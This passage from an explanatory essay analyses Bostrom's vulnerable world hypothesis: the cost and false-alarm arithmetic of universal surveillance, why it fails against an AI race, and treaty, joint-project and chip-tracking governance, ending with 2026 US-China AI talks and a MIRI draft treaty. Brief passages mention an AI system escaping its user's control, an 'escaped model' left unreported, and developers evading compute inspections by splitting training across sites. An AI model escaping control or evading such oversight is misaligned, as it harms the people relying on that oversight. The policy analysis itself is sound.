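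If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex that operates day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police may arrest the few wearers who carry on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

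To protect privacy, software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a variant, the system sends each suspicious clip, with identities removed, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least 10 of those citizens think it deserves a closer look. These protections limit who sees the recordings, but the system still records everyone all the time.

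Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about US$140 per person per year. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, so the system would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output for 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The system would therefore take about 0.9 per cent of world GDP by the first measure and 0.5 per cent by the second. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people, the shares would have been roughly 1.2 and 0.8 per cent, so Bostrom's figure was right at the time only if he meant purchasing power parity.

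The $140 is a threshold, not an estimate of the system's actual cost, and it has to cover the tag, the data connection, the analysis, the officers and any storage. Even a low-quality video stream of one megabit per second is almost 4 terabytes per person per year, so the operators would probably have to delete most footage soon after analysing it. Output per person also varies widely around the world average. At $140 per person, a country that produced $1,000 per person would have to spend 14 per cent of its output. Since a gap in one country could endanger all the others, richer states would probably have to pay for much of the system in poorer ones.

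Bostrom adds that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But those savings would require using it far more widely than the vulnerable world hypothesis justifies. By his own account, the hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes.

### False alarms and missed plotters

Suppose a test identifies all of the roughly 8,000 undeterrable people among the world's 8 billion and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. It will flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each undeterrable person, because there are so many more innocent people.

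Bostrom thinks that after an easy nuclear weapon had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The test would have to be ten times more accurate to meet even that standard:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Total flagged wrongly | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
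| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 |

He also imagines a frightened state imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. This is almost the same standard, since one plotter among 101 prisoners is just under 1 per cent. Someone flagged by the first test in the table has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of being a plotter.

The Panopticon can tolerate more false alarms than a policy of preventive imprisonment, because an alarm at first only leads an officer to look at video. Suppose the software wrongly flags each person on one day in 1,000, which makes 8 million false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to review, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them, a small workforce for a worldwide system. The citizen panels would be much less practical at this error rate, because they would need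 800 million viewings a day. Everyone on Earth, including children, would have to watch a stranger's footage about once every ten days.

At the same rate, if the errors were random, about 31 per cent of people would have an officer review their footage at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on people whose work looks suspicious, such as chemists, or electricians in a world where nuclear bombs were easy to make.

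Missed plotters could be a worse problem than false alarms. A system that caught 99 per cent of the 8,000 would still miss 80. If each could destroy one city, civilization might survive, but if each could release a pathogen that killed billions, one would be enough to destroy it. To miss fewer than one on average, the system would have to catch about 99.99 per cent. Making it more sensitive would also raise more false alarms. Plotters would try to fool the software, and engineers would have very few real attacks to test it on.

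A narrower system would avoid some of these drawbacks. Bostrom suggests that only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, or that the state might just keep people it only weakly suspects away from dangerous materials and equipment. Biologists could order DNA from a few closely monitored providers instead of buying their own synthesis machines, and some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff.

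The test that wrongly flags one person in 1,000 would flag about 100 innocent people among 100,000 laboratory workers. The number of innocent people flagged per plotter would be the same as before, unless laboratory workers were more or less dangerous than everyone else. But far fewer people would suffer, and most would presumably rather lose access to a laboratory than go to prison. However, such measures protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen, and only while an attack requires unusual materials or skills.

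### Why watching citizens does not stop a race

Surveillance is central to guarding against Type-1 vulnerabilities, where any one of many people might cause a disaster. It matters less for Type-2b, where many people each do a little damage. In the example of worse global warming, emissions take years to reach a dangerous level, the state can punish polluters afterwards, and the few who escape punishment do little harm. Surveillance does not solve the harder problem of getting enough states to adopt the rules.

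Bostrom gives examples of Type-2b dangers that might require closer surveillance. One is a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join. Another is an invention that lets criminal organizations expand far beyond their present size. In both cases the damage could grow too quickly for the state to rely on punishing people afterward.

Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help with Type-2a vulnerabilities, and he thinks it could easily make matters worse. The bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. If governments gain more control over their citizens without a reliable way to settle disputes with each other, they may become more dangerous to one another. Bostrom considers this at least as plausible as the opposite, but he does not try to measure it.

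This seriously limits how much surveillance could make an AI race safer. A government that can watch all its citizens is still free to race. A freedom officer might see engineers on a government project skip safety tests, but the officer would work for the government that wanted the project finished quickly. Closer surveillance could even help that government find employees who planned to warn the public.

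Other countries might not see what was happening either. It is hard to observe directly how governments adopt and use AI, so *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), a pilot study, proposes looking for traces of AI-written text in the documents they publish. Such traces might show that officials were using chatbots, but a secret weapons or superintelligence project would leave few.

Intelligence agencies are even harder to observe. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that they use advanced AI processing almost entirely in secret, and that the British government exempts them from many of the rules it does make.

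Domestic surveillance could still help in a race if it let a government prove that it was keeping a treaty, a possibility Bostrom mentions briefly. In a trust dilemma, such proof might be all the rivals need to cooperate. But the government would have to show the evidence to its rival, or to an inspectorate that both trusted, and prove that it had not edited the recordings or left out its military sites. A system that reports only to the domestic police does none of this, so treaty proposals add international verification, in some cases including the monitoring of AI researchers.

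A state could also use its powers to stop private developers. If the racing companies are all in one country, its government can order them all to slow down. It would hardly need neck-worn cameras to enforce the order, since companies that train the largest models have known addresses, use a lot of electricity and have data centres that inspectors can visit. But a government may see its companies as its entrants in an international race, which would give it the same reason to let them hurry as it would have if it were developing AI itself.

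### When a race becomes a Type-1 problem

A race among a few developers can turn into a Type-1 problem as dangerous AI becomes cheaper. Suppose the first system able to help its user devastate civilization costs $1 billion to build, and better chips and methods halve the cost every year. Building it would cost about $1 million after ten years and about $1,000 after twenty. The halving rate is illustrative, but with any steady fall in cost, small groups and then individuals could eventually afford the system.

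Copying could bring this about much sooner. A trained model is a set of files, so a thief who obtains them does not have to repeat the training. The thief would still need computers to run the model, which might keep most people from using it for a while. But once copies had spread widely, no government could be sure of finding them all.

If an AI system could escape its user's control, a careless person trying to make money with it might cause the same disaster as someone who wanted to end the world. The people to worry about would then include more than Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, and the estimate of 8,000 undeterrable people could be far too low for AI, though careless people are easier to deter than fanatics.

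AI would also be harder to police than a bomb or a pathogen. Someone who starts a dangerous program may type the same few commands as someone who starts a harmless one, and the program can then run on a distant computer while its owner sleeps. The Panopticon could capture everything people type and everything on their screens, even if they use encryption, but a government would probably learn more by monitoring the computers that run the programs.

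Bostrom notes that a destructive technology may at first require rare skills and equipment, so an average person may not be able to use it for several years. During that time, a state can screen the few people with access and prepare more lasting defences. For AI, the equivalent period lasts as long as only a few developers can build the most dangerous systems. An agreement to stop them during that period would involve watching companies and data centres. If the race continued until anyone could build or copy such a system, the only option left might be to watch everyone. People who fear mass surveillance therefore have a reason to support limits on the race.

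### How far AI surveillance had come by 2026

Before states used AI for surveillance, an officer had to look at each camera feed or listen to each call, so the number of officers limited how many people a state could follow closely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance as software takes over collecting data and identifying people. The authorities use the results for predictive policing, in which they try to act before an expected offence or protest.

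AI surveillance was spreading well before the current generation of AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite 2018 and 2019 reports by the AI Now Institute at New York University, which found that AI surveillance had expanded immensely in the United States, China and many other countries. Public concern and new regulation had barely slowed the introduction of facial recognition. Language models have since added the ability to sort large amounts of text. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) relays a warning that they could make it cheaper to identify political dissent automatically, and that people who think they are being watched may censor themselves.

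Democracies use these tools too. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) cites examples of facial recognition in Brazil and the United Kingdom, and of spyware in Poland, Greece and Mexico. A leaked document described in Cushing's *surveillance tech* (2026) shows that US immigration officials have access to smartphone location data and facial recognition apps. Privacy International thinks intelligence agencies can probably also use AI to map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

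The closest recent parallel to preventive policing comes from Delhi, where police relied on blunt measures such as shutting down mobile networks during student protests in July 2026. Kava and Karunakaran's *Explained* reports that the police also used facial recognition and smart glasses, and notes that India has no law dedicated to facial recognition. Activists challenged the surveillance in court, and AsiaOne's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* (2026) called the case a test of federal powers.

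By October the police were acting earlier. Before a demonstration on October 10, they detained more than 5,000 people, sent targeted warnings and closed train stations. *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India’s Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026) reports that they stopped the main organizers at their homes, at transport hubs and in airports before the protest could begin. Sinha is a critic of the policy, and his account does not separate the technology's effect from that of ordinary police work and closed stations.

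The Delhi operation shows that a state can stop a large gathering in advance, but stopping a lone attacker is harder. Police can learn of a protest because its organizers have to tell people where and when to meet, while a plotter tells as few people as possible. Police also succeed against a protest if they keep most people away, but they fail against plotters if they miss one. Many citizens supported the protest, so it falls well outside the acts that Bostrom's argument would justify suppressing.

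No country is known to have anything close to the High-tech Panopticon. Existing systems can recognize faces in many public places, track phones and search large collections of data. They do not continuously record what everyone does with their hands, and nobody has shown that they could find an unknown attacker as reliably as a Type-1 vulnerability would require.

### Building the system before the danger is visible

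Bostrom thinks a state that waited for the danger to appear before building the Panopticon could be too late. The system would take many years to build and make reliable, and more time to win political support, while a vulnerability might appear within days. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a result one week, and a blogger explaining the next week how anyone could use it for mass destruction.

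Bostrom proposes building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. If construction takes ten years, a state that waits for a warning before building will be exposed for nine years if the warning comes one year ahead, but not at all if it comes twenty years ahead. The argument therefore depends on how likely the warning time is to be shorter than the construction time, which Bostrom does not estimate.

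Bostrom accepts that a standby system would have some of the drawbacks of a working one, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on home cameras that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Such a system might be used lawfully for years and then come under the control of someone who ignored the law. Bostrom suggests that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That would be true if the careful project's safeguards survived the panic, but otherwise it would have supplied equipment for the kind of surveillance it was meant to prevent.

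Keeping the system on standby would also make it harder to ensure that it is reliable. Bostrom concedes in a note that faults may appear only after a period of normal operation. A state that rarely switched the system on would leave many of its faults undiscovered, and would first rely on it fully in an emergency where missing a single attacker might be fatal. To find the faults beforehand, the state would have to use the system on ordinary people for ordinary purposes, which would bring most of the drawbacks that standby was supposed to avoid.

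The operators would also need to know what to look for. Before anyone discovers the glass-and-battery bomb, they have no reason to suspect a person holding glass and a battery. Modern AI systems can follow a written description of a new danger, so updating the software might take hours instead of months. But if the first attackers learned of the method at the same time as the police, even a few hours could be too long.

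Bostrom observes that states' ability to monitor people in physical space is already growing quickly, helped by convenience and commercial use as well as policing. Much of the equipment for the Panopticon may therefore be installed anyway, which weakens the case for a special effort to build it and adds to the reasons for deciding early who may use the equipment and for what.

For AI, the timing argument is strongest if a model leaks. As long as dangerous systems require large data centres, governments should have some warning before individuals can build them, and can use that time to inspect the data centres and limit what developers train. If someone stole a finished model and published it, governments could suddenly lose that warning time. Better security at the few companies that hold such models would reduce this risk without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

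## Global governance by treaty, joint project or dominant state

Bostrom's remedy for dangers that come from states is global governance. Better security can prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but it cannot stop a foreign government from building one.

### What it takes to end a race

To end a race between states, someone has to set a rule clear enough for everyone to recognize a breach, such as a ban on training AI models above a certain size. Someone also has to detect breaches in time to stop them. And any state considering a breach has to expect to end up worse off than if it had kept the rule.

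A large prize makes cheating hard to deter. Suppose a state that cheats without getting caught gains G, while a state that gets caught loses its project and suffers a penalty P. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, a state expects to lose by cheating when p is greater than G/(G + P). If the prize and the penalty are equal, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats. If the prize is ten times the penalty, they have to catch more than about 91 per cent. A government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world will see the prize as enormous, so deterring it requires either almost perfect inspection or an extremely severe penalty.

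Fear of the technology, by contrast, reduces the incentive to cheat. A government that thinks it would probably lose control of a superintelligence expects to gain little by cheating, and if it expects to end up worse off, no penalty is needed to deter it. The calculation also assumes that inspectors catch a cheating state before it succeeds, because other states may be unable to punish a state that already has a working superintelligence.

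Bostrom requires only that states have a reliable way to handle the few problems that could devastate civilization. They could still quarrel over tariffs and fishing rights, and they would not need a world government that collects taxes or runs schools. He adds that in theory a single superpower could meet the requirement by imposing its will on everyone else. The requirement can therefore be met regardless of who runs the world order or whether anyone consented to it.

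An order of this kind might become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. By his definition, a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even norms that reliably enforce themselves. Narrow global governance does not have to go that far. The members of an AI treaty might stop every dangerous training run and still be free to amend the treaty, dismiss its director or dissolve it. But an enforcer that can prevent a superpower from building the most powerful technology available already has much of what a singleton needs, and the remaining difference is whether the members can still overrule it.

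There are three main forms that such governance could take. They differ in who makes the decisions, whom the enforcer can coerce, and how many developers of the most advanced AI remain:

| | Treaty with inspections | Joint project | Dominant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Member states, usually through a council and an agency | The partner governments and companies | One government |
| Who can be coerced | Weaker members, and great powers only if other great powers act together | Partners, mainly by threatening to exclude them | Everyone except the dominant state |
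| Frontier developers left | Several under limits, or none if the treaty bans the work | One among the partners, plus any rivals outside | One, or as many as the government permits |

### A treaty with inspections

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions, the first three of which form a treaty system. All of them rely on compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

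The first institution is national regulation. A developer planning a training run above a threshold, initially 10²⁶ FLOP, would have to notify its government and might later need permission. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one method, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

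The second institution is an International AI Agency, which would check that each country's regulation met a common standard. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also promote research and share the benefits. The third, a Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the standard by barring countries without the agency's certification from importing the most advanced chips.

Such a system has a great advantage over nuclear controls because far fewer companies make the goods involved. Belfield reports that each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Inspectors could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, and the largest training runs would be hard to hide. Belfield thought that by 2030 one run could take 5 gigawatts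 of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

But a cheat might not need a run of that size. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. A threshold that caught every dangerous run one year might then miss some the next year.

Losing access to chips is also a weaker penalty for a country that makes its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind, so the threat may still have some force. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China, and a country can only be penalized by losing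 chips it would otherwise have received. Washington would therefore have to offer China chips that it now refuses to sell.

Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did. If the race ends within a few years, only the first pieces might exist by then. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a much stricter agreement meant for quick adoption.

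### A joint project

Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs themselves. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to the largest technology companies or to a single state. It would also concentrate power, since four leading projects at the start might become one by the end.

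The partners would share the result, so they would no longer have a reason to race one another, but they would still be racing any country outside. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from five fully hostile and well-informed teams to two lowers the risk of disaster only from 83 to 67 per cent. The risk might be lower than in the model if pooling staff and chips gave the merged project a larger lead, or higher if the country outside took the merger as preparation for domination and became more hostile.

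Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last. This order makes sense if a strong alliance can negotiate on better terms, but it assumes that China would neither attack nor speed up while the alliance was forming. A project that included both superpowers from the start would avoid this problem, but each would have to share the technology it most wants to keep from the other, which is presumably why Belfield puts allies first.

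Bostrom has suggested a looser way of sharing in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies would keep developing AGI under government safety rules, but people and institutions worldwide could buy shares in them. A country whose citizens owned part of the winning company would lose less if its own developers came second. In the terms of Armstrong's model, shared ownership lowers enmity without requiring developers to merge.

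There is no evidence that shares would reduce enmity by much. Dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared military defeat, and the company's home government could seize foreign shares just when they became most valuable. But stock markets and company law already exist, so countries could adopt the model much faster than they could found a new agency. It could work with one developer or several. It does not give anyone the power to stop a state that insists on racing, so it could make a treaty easier to reach but could not replace one.

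### A dominant state

A sufficiently powerful state could forbid everyone else to build superintelligence. It could impose the rule without negotiating, send inspectors anywhere, and threaten whatever penalty it thought necessary. Bostrom grants that this version of global governance could work in theory.

Governance by a dominant state is a late remedy for race risk. A state can dominate through AI only by winning the race or coming close, so it will already have taken the risks that competition encourages. No one can enforce the rule against the dominant state either, and it might continue to take risks out of ambition or overconfidence.

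A state may also decline to use its advantage. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and had by far the world's largest economy, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. This was partly because it had only a handful of bombs in 1946, and a preventive war against a recent ally would probably have led to a long land war in Europe. Superintelligence might provide an advantage that is easier to use, but the example shows that being first with a new weapon does not automatically allow a country to keep others from acquiring it.

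Export controls are a much milder form of the same idea, since they also slow a rival without its consent. Bessent's remarks in November followed new restrictions that covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies could rent computing power. In Armstrong's model, such controls help if they lengthen the leader's lead and do harm if they increase enmity. The United States can observe the effect on the lead by counting chips, but the effect on enmity is much harder to measure.

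### The Baruch Plan

Governments have already tried to create strong global governance for a dangerous technology. In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of nuclear work, from uranium mines to plants producing bomb material. The committee doubted that inspectors could reliably tell whether a national plant was making fuel or bombs. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would prove a breach.

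Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile once the control system was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with states banning and destroying nuclear weapons before agreeing on controls. It also refused to give up the veto. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission voted 10 to 0 for the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

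The plan had a clear rule, strong inspections and an unusually severe penalty, but it failed because each side thought the other's order of steps would leave it exposed. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb, and even afterwards the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to make one. The Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm first and hope that a closed dictatorship would admit inspectors later.

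Both governments also probably lacked the will to reach an agreement. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested two nuclear weapons in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were under way. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control, but that by then they had no control over nuclear policy.

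A leading AI power could make the same kind of offer, promising to give up its advantage once it was satisfied with the controls. Its rivals would probably respond as the Soviet Union did. An AI agreement could avoid part of this difficulty by having both sides halt large training runs on the same day, but the leading country would still have its better models.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

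The nuclear controls that states eventually accepted were weaker. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons and do not have to accept the same inspections. Bostrom partly credits such treaties for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

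Nuclear inspections failed in different ways in Iraq and North Korea. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in places the inspectors did not see. The IAEA later gained wider inspection rights, but only in countries that agreed to them. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the government's account of its plutonium in 1992. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but no one was willing to impose a penalty severe enough to stop the program.

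Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and look for a shortfall, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. AI inspectors would have an extra difficulty, because a government can secretly copy a trained model without leaving anything missing. They would have to count chips or watch how people use them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other country has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected country has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the team enters.

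Four and a half days might be fast enough for AI. Belfield writes that the most capable systems take months to train. A team that knew which building to visit could therefore arrive during a training run, though finding the building would be harder than reaching it in time.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, under routine inspections. But international investigators concluded that Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the convention. When the United Kingdom accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, it asked inspectors to analyse samples in England and did not demand access to a Russian site.

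A country that demands an inspection risks finding nothing, revealing how its spies obtained their information and provoking a demand in return. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, though this deterrence would be hard to observe. But if governments hesitate to demand inspections even after a poisoning, the right to do so may be little help against a suspicious data centre, where nobody has yet been hurt. A treaty could reduce this hesitation by having an agency choose inspection sites on its own, so that no government has to make an accusation.

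### Why the ozone treaty worked

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members could not trade these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave outsiders a reason to join. A fund paid for the changes that poorer countries had to make. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

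The protocol solved a fairly easy Type-2b problem. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available at a tolerable price, and no government thought its survival depended on aerosol propellants. For rich countries, the benefits of acting were much larger than the costs. G was small in the calculation above, so modest penalties were enough.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement uses trade restrictions similar to those in the ozone treaty, and AI chips also come from very few companies. An AI treaty might work like the ozone one if governments saw unsafe superintelligence only as a danger to themselves, but as long as they see it as the key to military supremacy, the history of efforts to control nuclear weapons is a better guide.

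### How much certainty is enough

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a lesson for AI from the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the only kind that inspectors would have had to check on site.

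Daley concludes that each number expressed a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Neither came from science. If there had been 20 unexplained tremors a year, three inspections would have covered 15 per cent of them and seven would have covered 35 per cent, so a cheat would have had a good chance of escaping detection either way. Governments will have to make the same kind of judgement about AI, even with excellent monitoring technology.

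Daley examines a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and data centres to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips. If something looked wrong, it could ask to visit a site under agreed restrictions. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

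Daley's main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Records detailed enough to prove that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also expose its military work or a company's methods. If the government shares less, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use those doubts to demand still more access. Better AI tools for analysing the records do not solve this problem, because they find more cheats but also extract more secrets from the same data, which gives governments another reason to withhold it.

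He thinks the two countries could agree on advance warning more easily than on a limit on capability, since both could continue their projects while avoiding surprises. Warning would help if they most feared a secret breakthrough. But without a limit, it might also tempt the leading country to cut its precautions when it saw a rival close behind, as in Armstrong's model.

Daley also concedes that his bargain works only if both sides want it. A government that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would lose that advantage by warning its rival. Cold War treaties rested partly on acceptance that each side could destroy the other, and he thinks an AI race might not offer a similar basis for restraint.

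### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The United States and China were talking regularly about AI by the end of 2026, but they had not agreed to limit its development. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they decided at a May summit in Beijing to begin safety talks. The first took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

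Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and established a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement uses "AI", so the dialogue covers much more than AI beyond human ability. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, although Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit.

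Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American statement did not define an incident. Without a definition, a government that keeps quiet about an escaped model can say that it had nothing to report. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the next talks settle which events count, how soon a government must report them, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to do so. This would bring the channel closer to a rule. The account also called for more countries to have a voice.

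Those talks were due in November, but it is unclear whether a separate session took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On November 24, after the Shenzhen meeting, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as scheduled for November.

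Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, and the known result concerns weapons. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He referred to "any military decisions" at one point and only "major military actions" at another. The narrower version might still let a machine choose the targets of many small attacks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

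Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that the three leaders reached agreements on nuclear risks. This suggests that rivals can still discuss their most dangerous weapons, though the agreements do not restrict AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips unresolved. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

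The United Nations has even less power over the race. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it, but neither can inspect a data centre or punish a government. Trump drew attention in September 2026 by using the term "super intelligence" in a speech to the UN. Days later, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made clear that the United States did not want such discussions to lead to international control.

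These steps only begin to address the three tasks of global governance. Governments can send warnings through the incident channel, but they don't have to. The military understanding contains a vague rule and provides for no inspectors or penalty. Both countries can still train any model they like. If the race is a trust dilemma, regular talks could gradually make each government more confident that the other would accept a limit, but in a prisoner's dilemma, talks alone would not change what either side wants to do.

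### The case against binding rules

Kratsios said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The objection is partly that Americans could not vote out an international agency that restricted their companies. It is also that an agency created to stop one kind of training run might later claim authority over much else.

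American officials also regard their lead as protection. Bessent called it the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks, and Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. On this view, a binding limit would give up a real advantage in exchange for a promise. The argument is reasonable for attacks by others, but a lead does not protect a country from losing control of its own system, and may mean that the accident happens at home.

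Another objection is that a treaty would constrain honest countries more than dishonest ones. An American company that broke it would risk exposure by employees, journalists and courts, while a secret Chinese project might face none of these. Inspections are meant to correct this imbalance, but they can miss what a determined government hides, as they did in Iraq in the 1980s. The objection is strong against a treaty that relies on national reporting but weaker against one that requires chips to be tracked from the factory onward, at least until the suspected country can make enough chips of its own.

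People who reject binding rules can still support talks for practical reasons. The former officials in Chow's article think discussing safety would give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. That could keep the talks going even without mutual trust. But if each side attends mainly to learn about the other, both will be careful about what they reveal.

Abiri proposes a less demanding next step, in which the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could impose the resulting standards on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors or putting itself under any agency's authority. The standards would cover models that companies sell to the public, but not a superintelligence that a government kept secret for its own use.

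## A draft treaty against superintelligence: tracking chips and monitoring researchers

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt the training of larger AI models, which standards for released models would let every government continue. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

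Scher and colleagues admit that governments are not ready to sign and that many of their numbers are guesses. But they specify in unusual detail who would watch whom, so their draft gives a good idea of how much policing a halt would need.

### What the agreement would forbid

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will reach that level, so Scher and colleagues limit something inspectors can measure, which is the computation used in training:

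| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run beforehand |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded it. People could keep using those models. The draft also allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

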